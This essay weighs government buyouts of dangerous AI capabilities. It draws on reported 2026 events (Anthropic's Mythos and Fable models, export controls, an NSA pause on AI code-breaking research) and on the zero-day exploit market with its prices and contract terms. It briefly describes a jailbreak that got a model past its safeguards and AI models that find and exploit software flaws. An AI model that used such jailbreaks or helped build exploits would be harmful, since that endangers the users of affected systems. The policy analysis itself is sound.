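# Should governments buy up dangerous AI capabilities to keep them off the market?

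## What it would mean to buy an AI capability in order to withhold it

A government that wants to keep a dangerous technology out of other hands can ban it or pay for it. In an AI buyout, a government pays an AI developer, or someone who has used AI to find something dangerous, so that others cannot obtain the capability or finding. The government may buy the thing itself, exclusive rights to it, or a promise not to sell it. Buyouts are one form of withholding, which means keeping a capability or finding from general release, whether the government or the developer decides to do so.

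Suppose a company is testing a new AI model, and the model finds a way to break into an operating system that runs on hundreds of millions of machines. The company could report the flaw to the system's maker or look for a buyer. A government agency hears about it and offers to pay for it, on condition that nobody else gets it.

The offer is imaginary, but the rest of the example comes from a real case. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by the company's account can find and exploit flaws that software makers do not know about. Anthropic decided against a broad release. According to an article in Just Security, it gave access to only a few operators of critical infrastructure and set aside $100 million for them to secure their systems, in an effort called Project Glasswing. The legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) observe in *Radical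 Optionality* that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law.

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can refuse a request or cut off a customer. An open-weight release gives up that control, because anyone can download the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national-security plan for AI, points out that people who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards and adapt it for harmful work, and that nobody can recall weights once they are published.

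The flaw in the example is a zero-day vulnerability, which means the software's maker doesn't know about it and no fix exists. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Both the exploit and the model's skill at writing it are hazardous capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do, or has found, that would help people cause serious harm if widely available.

### What the government would get, and what the seller would keep

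The agency in the example is buying a single finding, which consists of a description of the flaw and perhaps the exploit. The company still has its own copy and the model that found the flaw, and the employees who worked on it remember it. The model can find the same flaw again, possibly for a customer who asks the right question, and it can find others. Buying one finding therefore achieves little unless the company also restricts the model.

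A government could instead buy the model's weights, which are stored as a very large file, and the contract could oblige the company to delete every copy it holds. If the company complies, it can no longer run that model, but it still has the training code, data, computers and staff it needs to train a replacement. The government would also have to take the deletion largely on trust, because nothing goes missing when someone copies a file.

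Under a deal for exclusive access, the company keeps the weights, runs the model for the government, and agrees not to serve anyone else. Such a deal can protect people only as well as the company protects its servers. Winter and Bullock note that a developer with secure weights can delay release until suitable security measures are in place, but that a foreign power with its own copy can already use the model however it likes.

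The hardest thing to take off the market is the know-how to build another such model, which includes training methods, the choice of data, and knowledge of what fails. Hendrycks and colleagues count both research ideas and model weights among AI's core secrets. Much of this know-how is in people's heads, so the seller would still have it after selling it to the government. To remove it from circulation, a government would have to hire the researchers or pay them to stop their work, and even then a rival laboratory may have worked out the same methods.

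The government is therefore mostly buying a promise about how the seller will behave afterwards. An agency that pays for the file without securing that promise gets a copy but doesn't keep the capability off the market.

### Why information is harder to buy than uranium

When a state buys a kilogram of enriched uranium, the seller no longer has it. Inspectors can weigh it, seal it and come back next year to check that it is still there. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips the same way, and they say this could work because chips are physical. They describe algorithms and data as intangible, and exploits and model weights are intangible too.

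Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why goods of this sort trade badly. Anyone who buys a piece of information can reproduce it at little or no cost, so a single sale can end the seller's monopoly. Property law helps only in part, because using information tends to reveal it and employees carry it from firm to firm. Buyers also cannot tell what information is worth before a sale without seeing it, and a buyer who has seen it "has in effect acquired it without cost". This problem is now known as Arrow's information paradox. Arrow suggests that a buyer who must decide without seeing the information may rely on the average value of such information in the past, and will then pay too much for some items and miss others.

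Arrow worried that information would spread too little. Copying it costs almost nothing, so it is efficient to give a harmless discovery to everybody. With a hazardous capability, the aim is to prevent spread, and each obstacle he found to owning information is also an obstacle to containing it.

Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that a buyer can often know in advance whether information is relevant, but may still doubt whether the seller was capable of acquiring it and will disclose it reliably. This fits the example rather well, because an intelligence agency knows without reading an exploit that it cares about break-ins to a common operating system, and it can ask for a demonstration on its own machine. It is much less clear how anyone would demonstrate that no other copy exists. Price is also a problem. Zeckhauser (1996), in *The challenge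 of contracting for technological information*, notes that such information is difficult to count and value, and that sellers often charge different parties different prices for it.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes a way round the paradox that uses AI, and begins with a simple model of the failure. Let ω be the value of an invention and α₀ the share of that value the inventor can realise alone. Once the inventor reveals anything, the buyer can take it without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing and ends up with α₀ω, while the buyer ends up with zero. In ordinary commerce this is a lost trade, but it is worse in a buyout because the finding stays with someone who still has to earn α₀ω from it in some other way.

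The remedy is for each side to send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read, to inspect the invention and bargain. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a follow-up study, explains that if the agents agree, the environment releases the details and the payment commitment together. If they do not, it deletes everything from the negotiation, so the buyer learns nothing.

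A government that buys an AI capability in order to withhold it needs to make sure that the seller does not keep it too. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which someone offers to sell secret names to the KGB, which will not pay without checking them first. A pill that makes the buyer forget the names if he declines to pay lets the KGB check them without being able to keep them for free. The KGB can then insist that the seller also take a pill, so that he forgets the names after the sale. A buyout needs an equivalent of this second pill. Engineers can erase an AI agent inside a sealed computer, but they cannot erase what a company's research staff know.

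### Degrees of compulsion

Payment is one way a government can get a developer to withhold something, and a fairly gentle one. The mildest is a request, which a company can in theory decline. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked AI companies in 2026 to pause work on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The policy writer Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks developers go along with such requests partly because they fear what officials would otherwise impose, which makes a request more like an order than it looks.

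In a purchase, the government offers a price and the developer can refuse it. An exclusive licence also requires the developer's consent but binds for longer. The developer keeps ownership but can't supply anyone else until the licence expires. If the government instead orders the developer to withhold the capability and pays compensation, the developer can't refuse, and the two sides can argue only about the amount. US patent law has something similar in the secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose an invention.

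A ban forces a developer to withhold a capability without compensation. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including some of its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, recounts in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling access for all customers.

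One reason a government might pay for a capability instead of banning it is constitutional, at least in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. It argues that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, meaning a bar on speech before anyone has spoken, and that limits on open release or on access through a developer's servers would raise a similar problem. On that reading, the government's power to compel is weakest over know-how, which is also what a seller is least able to give up. A developer who has agreed by contract to keep quiet ordinarily has much less to challenge in court.

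### Burying, using and disclosing

A government that buys a capability also has to decide what to do with it. It can suppress the capability so that nobody uses it. This may be the only sensible purpose for buying a recipe for a pathogen with no vaccine. But suppressing the discovery of a software flaw leaves every affected machine open to the next person who finds it.

The established practice with software exploits is to buy them for use. *Should the U.S. Government Change Its Approach to Zero-Day Exploits?* (2014), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, describes how the United States buys them for its intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Such a purchase counts as a buyout only if the seller agrees to supply nobody else. An agency that buys an exploit to withhold it can also easily drift into using it, since it now owns a working exploit.

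A government can also buy software flaws in order to disclose them so that they get fixed. Dan Geer, then chief of information security at In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that serves the CIA, called in 2014 for the US government to make public the flaws it purchases. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes Geer's larger plan as cornering the market in vulnerabilities and fixing them all. Schneier accepts that this would improve security if flaws are scarce, while the FBI and the intelligence agencies object that it would amount to unilateral disarmament. The plan also depends on the flaws being fixable. A software maker can patch a flaw, but there is no patch for a model's general skill at finding flaws, and a government that disclosed the model's weights would release the capability it had paid to withhold.

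### Proposals to own or lock down AI

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about who should own entire AI companies. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take them over because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* supports public ownership only if investors reject the companies, and its plan gives executives and shareholders no golden parachute. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that AI companies give half of their equity to a public fund, which would pay Americans a 5% annual dividend, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). President Trump's administration had already taken stakes in firms such as Intel, and Chalfant (2026), in *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*, describes the Sanders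 bill as a closely related approach that would also give the government a way to influence AI development.

Opponents see state ownership as a mistake in itself. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Adam Thierer rejects political control of AI more broadly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would keep development in private companies with shareholders around the world and reduce the risk that a state expropriates them. But ownership matters less to withholding than either side implies, because shares do not keep any particular capability off the market, and a treasury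 that collects half the profits has some reason to want it sold.

Other writers care less about ownership than about security. Hendrycks and colleagues would guard weights against terrorists and insiders, and would have states agree never to release models with the skill of an expert virologist. They think it implausible that AI companies could be secured against a rival superpower's spies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted a government-run project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and a ban on private work on the most powerful systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes instead that the government itself build models that may be dangerous, to learn what they can do before companies build similar ones.

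Leicht expects the security agencies to take more control whatever anyone proposes, and would spread the power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend heavily on expertise and information now. They don't recommend wider emergency powers, because officials could use them against companies or political opponents.

None of these writers proposes paying a developer to keep a specific capability off the market, and nobody seems to have done so elsewhere. Geer's plan comes closest, but it concerns software flaws, which would eventually be published. The case for buyouts therefore has to rest on precedents, chiefly the trade in secret vulnerabilities, secrecy orders on patents, and other state purchases meant to take something out of circulation.

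### The case for and the case against

One argument for buyouts is that a developer who would lose money by withholding a capability has a reason to hide it or sell it elsewhere, and payment gives the developer a reason to come forward and help. The losses could be large. A commentator in *White House will ad hoc decide who can individually access* asks whether AI development can keep paying for itself if the only customers are those who pass a national security check. Anthropic accepted such losses voluntarily with Mythos, but a less scrupulous or poorer company might not, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* cautions policymakers that one company's restraint is not a system of governance. A buyout also gives the state time in which software makers can repair their products and hospitals or power companies can install the repairs, which is how Anthropic used its own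 delay.

One objection to buyouts is that a government that keeps buying ends up with a stockpile of working weapons, which its agencies will be tempted to use when they should be getting the underlying flaws fixed. A reliable buyer also gives people a reason to produce more of what it buys, or to threaten release in order to raise the price. Each purchase creates another copy that someone may steal. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cautions governments against any plan that needs the consent of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, since the company and its partner Microsoft might replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. A large enough payment could answer that worry for one company, but the government would also have to pay every competitor that reached the same capability,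 whom the first deal would not bind, and payment would not work on a company whose owners preferred to publish.

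## How the US government withholds AI capabilities without buying them

Between April and December 2026, American AI companies held back several models and findings, sometimes by their own choice and sometimes because the government asked or ordered them to. Nobody has reported that the government paid for any of this. A buyout would be worth its price only if it got the government something it can't already get for free.

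### Anthropic's own decision on Mythos

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April, no official used any legal power over the company, and nobody compensated it for the lost sales or the cost of Project Glasswing.

Anthropic and the government were on bad terms at the time. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it refused to loosen contract terms that barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. No US company had received that label before, according to the R Street Institute. Mythos may have improved Anthropic's standing a little. After the company unveiled it, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies work around the label and adopt Anthropic's new models.

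By the time Axios published that article, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, so Anthropic was no longer keeping the capability off the market by withholding its own model. Officials were already discussing whether the government should review new models before release. Some wanted the government to see each model first without the power to block it, and President Trump soon adopted something close to that.

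### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and can work with officials to choose the other trusted partners who will receive it.

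The order cites the president's general authority but no particular statute. Section 3 rules out any mandatory licence for new models. According to an essay in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a licence without an existing statute to support it or a new one from Congress.

The order doesn't provide for paying developers either. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that agencies have to carry it out with money they already have. A company that takes part gets confidentiality terms, protection for its intellectual property and closer collaboration with the security agencies, but it may face more probing questions about its models' design and training data. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a government store of sensitive model details could attract attackers, and that the scheme will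 have gaps if major developers stay out.

The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's actions, points out in *Under the Radar* that the early-access scheme has another gap because it covers only models that a company plans to release. Developers use their newest models internally first, and the institute estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of any model the public knew about. It also writes that the government has no visibility into some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. The institute suggests extending the scheme to internal models, making access compulsory, or having companies report regularly on their best unreleased systems.

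Agencies reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but had not published it by October. That month, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Export controls on two working models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that led it to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The two models have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was meant for the general public.

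The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that this found only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company added that the government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, and that officials had since given it only verbal evidence of a problem. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and its account is hard to check because the government published neither its evidence nor the letter.

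The legal basis was export control law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

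Commerce often sends such letters privately to chip exporters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says this one was new in its breadth, since it applied to every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill now before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power.

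A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein concludes that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to a summary of his argument in Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls. They included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again worldwide the next day.

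Nobody has reported any compensation for the nineteen days. In return for its cooperation, Anthropic regained the right to sell its own products. It promised to give federal authorities future models to test before release, to set up research teams to address the government's concerns, and to develop a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The government had therefore used a compulsory order to obtain the early access that Trump's executive order had left voluntary. Lutnick wrote afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, which is hard to reconcile with the executive order's statement that it creates no approval requirement.

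Officials apparently first asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily. Bove, citing Politico, writes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the requests. If so, this is the only episode of 2026 in which a developer is known to have refused to withhold something, and the government responded with compulsion instead of offering to pay.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while controls applied to Anthropic's models. According to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model but agreed to do so when the White House asked. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman announced this to users as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared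 the company for a broad launch.

The government used no formal power over OpenAI and paid it nothing. The company hoped that cooperating would speed up general release. It said publicly that it didn't think such a process should become the "long-term default", as quoted by the risk analysis firm RANE (2026).

Sources disagree about how voluntary this was. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases. But CNBC's sources said that officials were now deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice that had belonged to the developers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic served as an implicit threat to everyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What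 Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 launched. The timing supports this view, since OpenAI gave way two weeks after its main competitor lost its best products overnight.

By September OpenAI was restricting models without any reported government request. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest capabilities in that area. OpenAI may well have done this out of concern about the model's risks, but after June AI companies also had a commercial reason to restrict a model before officials did.

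### The pause in cryptography research

The most far-reaching episode involved mathematical findings. Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without the key. If an AI system finds an easier way to solve one of them, every product that relies on that problem becomes less secure, and the remedy is to switch to a different kind of encryption.

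Anthropic was still publishing such work openly in the summer. On 28 July it announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They had also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

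Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work, which helps explain why the administration asked for a pause.

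On 6 December, Reuters gave the fullest account of what followed, in a story that The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Its two unnamed sources said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to one of them, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, Google's had effectively stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused recently. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. The pause can't have covered publication of all cryptographic work, because Anthropic released papers in late November on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers.

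According to Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, the public learned of the pause in pieces, mostly from leaks. The Information reported that OpenAI was holding back from code-breaking mathematics, the New York Times then reported the NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters added Google. Amid these reports, on 2 December, the NSA and a group of technology companies warned that some important encryption was weaker than people had believed. VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than even the AI companies had expected.

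On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new federal standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

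The two companies did not mention a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is an odd argument for them to endorse, given Reuters' report that they had just slowed their own research.

The NSA asked for the pause and does not seem to have used any legal power to obtain it, whereas in 1978 it used patent secrecy orders to silence outside inventors. No one has reported a payment. In return, the companies helped decide when the public would learn of the weaknesses, and the White House promoted their statement alongside one from the Director of National Intelligence.

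#### The rules the NSA has proposed

The NSA is now considering firmer restrictions. According to Reuters' sources, it has sent AI companies draft rules that would require people in the industry to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. The rules would also limit how far commercial users of AI could search for weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA might require companies to show it any significant code-breaking finding first.

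Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun restricting their customers in this way, so that part would change little for them. The clearances could affect them much more. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports experts' warnings that foreign employees would probably have to stop working on this research, even if they had begun it themselves. The America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half of the researchers at the top AI companies are foreign nationals. The first look would extend the government's early access from finished models to individual discoveries, including ones that a company never intended to sell.

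Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The government requires clearances for contractors who do secret work, but has rarely required them for theoretical science. Such a rule would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control advanced encryption programs. If compulsory, it could also face the constitutional objection that Mark and Scher raise against classifying AI research.

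### Models the administration has reportedly rejected

VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". This may matter more than the pause itself. He likens it to a secret regulatory regime and admits that it is not entirely clear why officials keep it hidden.

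VandeHei doesn't name the models, their developers or the reasons, and he may be including Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, whose restriction was public. If there are others, nobody outside the government and the companies knows what legal power officials used or whether the developers agreed willingly. There is no sign that anyone was compensated. The America First Policy Institute worried in the summer that internal models escaped the government's attention. VandeHei's report suggests that the government now knows about some of them, but officials can't examine a model they don't know exists.

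### Two verdicts on the government's role

Altman defends the government's authority over this kind of research, even though his company had reason to resent the restrictions. On a podcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said encryption was something of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. He thinks the government is right to decide for itself who gets to see which findings, and when.

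The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the plan will fail because, as he told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Researchers in other countries can look for the same weaknesses, so restrictions at home would give them an advantage. Wheatley reports that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated by the pause and that some feared Chinese developers would catch up. Soghoian also distrusts the NSA because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and he says outsiders never know which of those aims is behind its decisions.

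Altman and Soghoian are mostly answering different questions. The government could be the right body to decide and still be unable to keep a mathematical result secret for long. If it only wants to give defenders a head start, it doesn't need a lasting monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, plan to move their systems to new encryption by the middle of 2027. Soghoian's objection is strongest against a pause with no end date, and no one has announced an end date for this one. The same objection would apply equally to a buyout, because a buyout binds only the seller.

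### What payment would have added

Paying Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have gained the government little in the cryptography case. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses promptly without any reward, and all three companies apparently stopped work when asked. But these companies are unusually exposed to government pressure. Bove points out that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, and that investors had to consider the risk that the government would switch off its models again.

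The government has less leverage over a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has no product to shut down, or over an independent researcher who finds a weakness with a rented model. Either could keep quiet, so each has to weigh what they will lose by reporting against the penalty for silence and the chance of getting caught. Events in 2026 made reporting look unattractive, because the companies that told the NSA about their progress had to stop that work and may have to take foreign colleagues off it. A cautious company might decide not to test its models for code-breaking. Payment would reduce the loss from reporting, but it would go to the company and do little for a researcher who wanted to publish.

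An offer of money might also have avoided the clash over Fable and the government's use of a doubtful legal power, but that is far from certain. Anthropic believed the jailbreak was trivial, and a company about to list its shares could have wanted an enormous sum to withdraw a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The stronger argument for payment may be that it would give the government a reason to check its evidence. In June, Anthropic and its customers bore the cost of the shutdown, so officials lost no money from their budgets if the evidence was weak. An agency that had to cover nineteen days of lost sales would have had good reason to check first whether GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. If it could, paying Anthropic alone would have wasted money.

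A budget request would also give Congress something to examine, unlike private requests that officials make under an unpublished framework. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use the present system to hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. Payment would not remove that danger, since a president could just as easily overpay a favoured company. Both the center and Anthropic would prefer a law that lets the government block a dangerous model through a set procedure, and the center wants that law to require disclosure and court review. Such a law could expose the government's decisions to scrutiny without any payment. Payment makes the cost of withholding visible only if someone publishes the amount, and the NSA's budget is classified.

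## Buying secrets: the market in zero-day vulnerabilities

No government is known to have paid an AI developer to withhold a capability, but governments have bought zero-day exploits for at least twenty years. Buyers and sellers in this market have had to work out how to trade something that the seller can copy and the buyer can't freely inspect. Their contract terms are the obvious starting point for drafting an AI buyout.

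Agencies buy exploits largely because they can't make enough of their own. According to Lawfare, many US agencies have a legitimate interest in hacking tools but lack the size, skills or focus to build them. Firms that sell spyware to governments also need exploits, and Google's *Buying Spying* describes these firms as well-paying customers. Both agencies and spyware firms often buy through brokers, which are firms that buy vulnerabilities and exploits from the people who find them, then resell them.

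### From finder to agency

In a 2007 paper, the security researcher Charlie Miller described how he sold an exploit for a common Linux program to a US government agency. He had no way to look up the going rate. He asked for $80,000, and the agency agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked too little. But the agency made the price depend on the exploit working against a particular version of Linux, and he eventually settled for $50,000. He lost another sale because Microsoft patched the flaw, which was in PowerPoint, while he was negotiating.

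A broker would have solved some of Miller's problems, because brokers know which agencies want what and roughly how much they will pay. One who called himself the Grugq told Forbes in 2012 that he took 15% of each sale. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential connectors in the trade, but so opaque that existing policy barely reaches them. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study of the US and Chinese supply chains, adds that middlemen drive up costs and erode trust between finders and agencies. A finder who sells through a broker may never learn who the customer is or be able to tell that customer who else has seen the code.

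A buyer wants proof that an exploit works before paying for it. The finder can avoid Arrow's paradox by using the exploit to break into a device that the buyer has set up, without handing over the code. This doesn't prove that the software's maker is unaware of the flaw or that nobody else has bought the exploit, and a buyer who records what happens on the device may be able to work out the flaw. Alternatively, both sides can let a broker test the code. A broker who steals one exploit will find it hard to get others, so an established broker has some reason to be honest.

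The two sides then agree on a price and on exclusivity, which is the finder's promise not to sell to anyone else. When Andy Greenberg of Forbes published a list of typical prices in 2012, he assumed that the sale was exclusive, that the exploit worked on the latest version of the software, and that the software's maker was not told. A buyer who wants to use an exploit needs the maker not to know, because a patch would make the exploit worthless.

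Greenberg also reported that buyers sometimes paid in instalments, which stopped if the flaw was patched. Suppose an agency pays $400,000 on delivery and $100,000 a month for the next six months. If the maker fixes the flaw after two months, the finder gets $600,000 instead of $1 million. The finder therefore has a good reason not to tip off the maker or sell the flaw to a careless criminal whose attacks would attract attention.

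But the finder also loses his remaining instalments if the flaw is patched for reasons he can't control. The maker may discover the flaw unaided, or the agency may use the exploit so clumsily that someone notices. The finder usually can't tell which of these happened, so he will want more money at the start. Instalments also don't deter a discreet second sale. If the second buyer is another intelligence service that uses the exploit sparingly, the flaw stays unpatched and the first buyer keeps paying.

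An agency that bought a flaw to give the software maker time to fix it would need to change this term. Under the usual contract, the seller earns more the longer the flaw stays open. The agency's payments should instead continue after the patch and stop if anyone else is found to have the exploit. The agency would have to detect this, which is much harder than checking whether the maker has issued a patch.

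In the last step, delivery, the agency receives the code and an explanation of the flaw, and may also pay the seller to keep the exploit working as the software changes. Finders in the United States often reach agencies only through a large defence contractor. DeSombre Bernsen writes that US procurement favours such contractors and insists on extreme accuracy, trust and stealth, which pushes agencies towards a few very expensive exploits. Chinese agencies outsource more freely and on shorter contracts. They also keep using flaws against unpatched machines after the flaws become public, so they get more use out of each purchase.

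### The second buyer

Exclusivity is the contract term that matters most in a buyout and the hardest to enforce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* points out that a buyer can't be certain a broker won't resell an exploit, or that the finder isn't offering it to several brokers at once. A buyer who suspects that others have the same exploit will want to use it quickly, before one of them exposes it.

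Resale is tempting because it costs the seller almost nothing. Emails leaked in 2015 from the Italian spyware firm Hacking Team showed that it had bought an Adobe Flash exploit from a Russian freelancer for $45,000. The sale was non-exclusive, so he was free to sell the same code again. A dishonest seller can also resell an exploit he has sold as exclusive, and collect the higher price for exclusivity each time. The cheated buyer may never find out, because another agency using the same exploit may have bought it from someone who found the flaw independently.

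The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the risk is smallest in trusted channels where the same parties deal repeatedly. That makes sense, because a firm that sells to the same agency every year would lose all its future business there over one betrayal. This incentive is much weaker for a finder who expects to make a single large sale or is about to retire.

Even an honest seller can't make its staff forget an exploit. In July 2026, Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police forces and other customers, sued a former contractor, Mario Del Gaudio. According to 9to5Mac, the complaint says he worked for Magnet from November 2023 to November 2024 on one of its most sensitive iPhone exploits. He later became affiliated with Paradigm Shift, a Spanish security firm that in June published a detailed account of an iPhone exploit called usbliter8. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm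 sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reports Magnet's allegations that usbliter8 came from its own secret work and that publication caused "irreparable harm".

According to Cult of Mac, Apple can't patch this flaw because it sits in read-only hardware in phones with the A12 and A13 chips. Magnet's tool should still work on those phones, so the company has mainly lost its exclusivity. Under a contract whose payments stop when a patch appears, this loss would not have counted as a breach.

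The Chinese government has tried to control the sellers. DeSombre Bernsen writes that since 2016 China has been channeling exploits from the East Asian market to its military and intelligence services, partly to keep those exploits from the United States. Buying an exploit to deny it to a rival is close to a buyout, although China also wants to use what it gets. Besides paying for exploits, China has required companies since 2021 to report flaws in their products to the government within two days.

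### What exploits cost

Most sales are secret, so the public learns about prices from leaks, journalists and the lists that some brokers publish to attract finders. The table shows top prices for phone exploits from Greenberg's list and from four brokers: Zerodium in the United States, Crowdfense and Advanced Security Solutions in the United Arab Emirates, and Operation Zero in Russia.

| Date | Source | Exploit | Top price |
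|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Forbes | iPhone | $250,000 |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone, through a web page or message | $1 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, with no click by the victim | $2 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android, with no click by the victim | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android, full attack | $20 million |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million |
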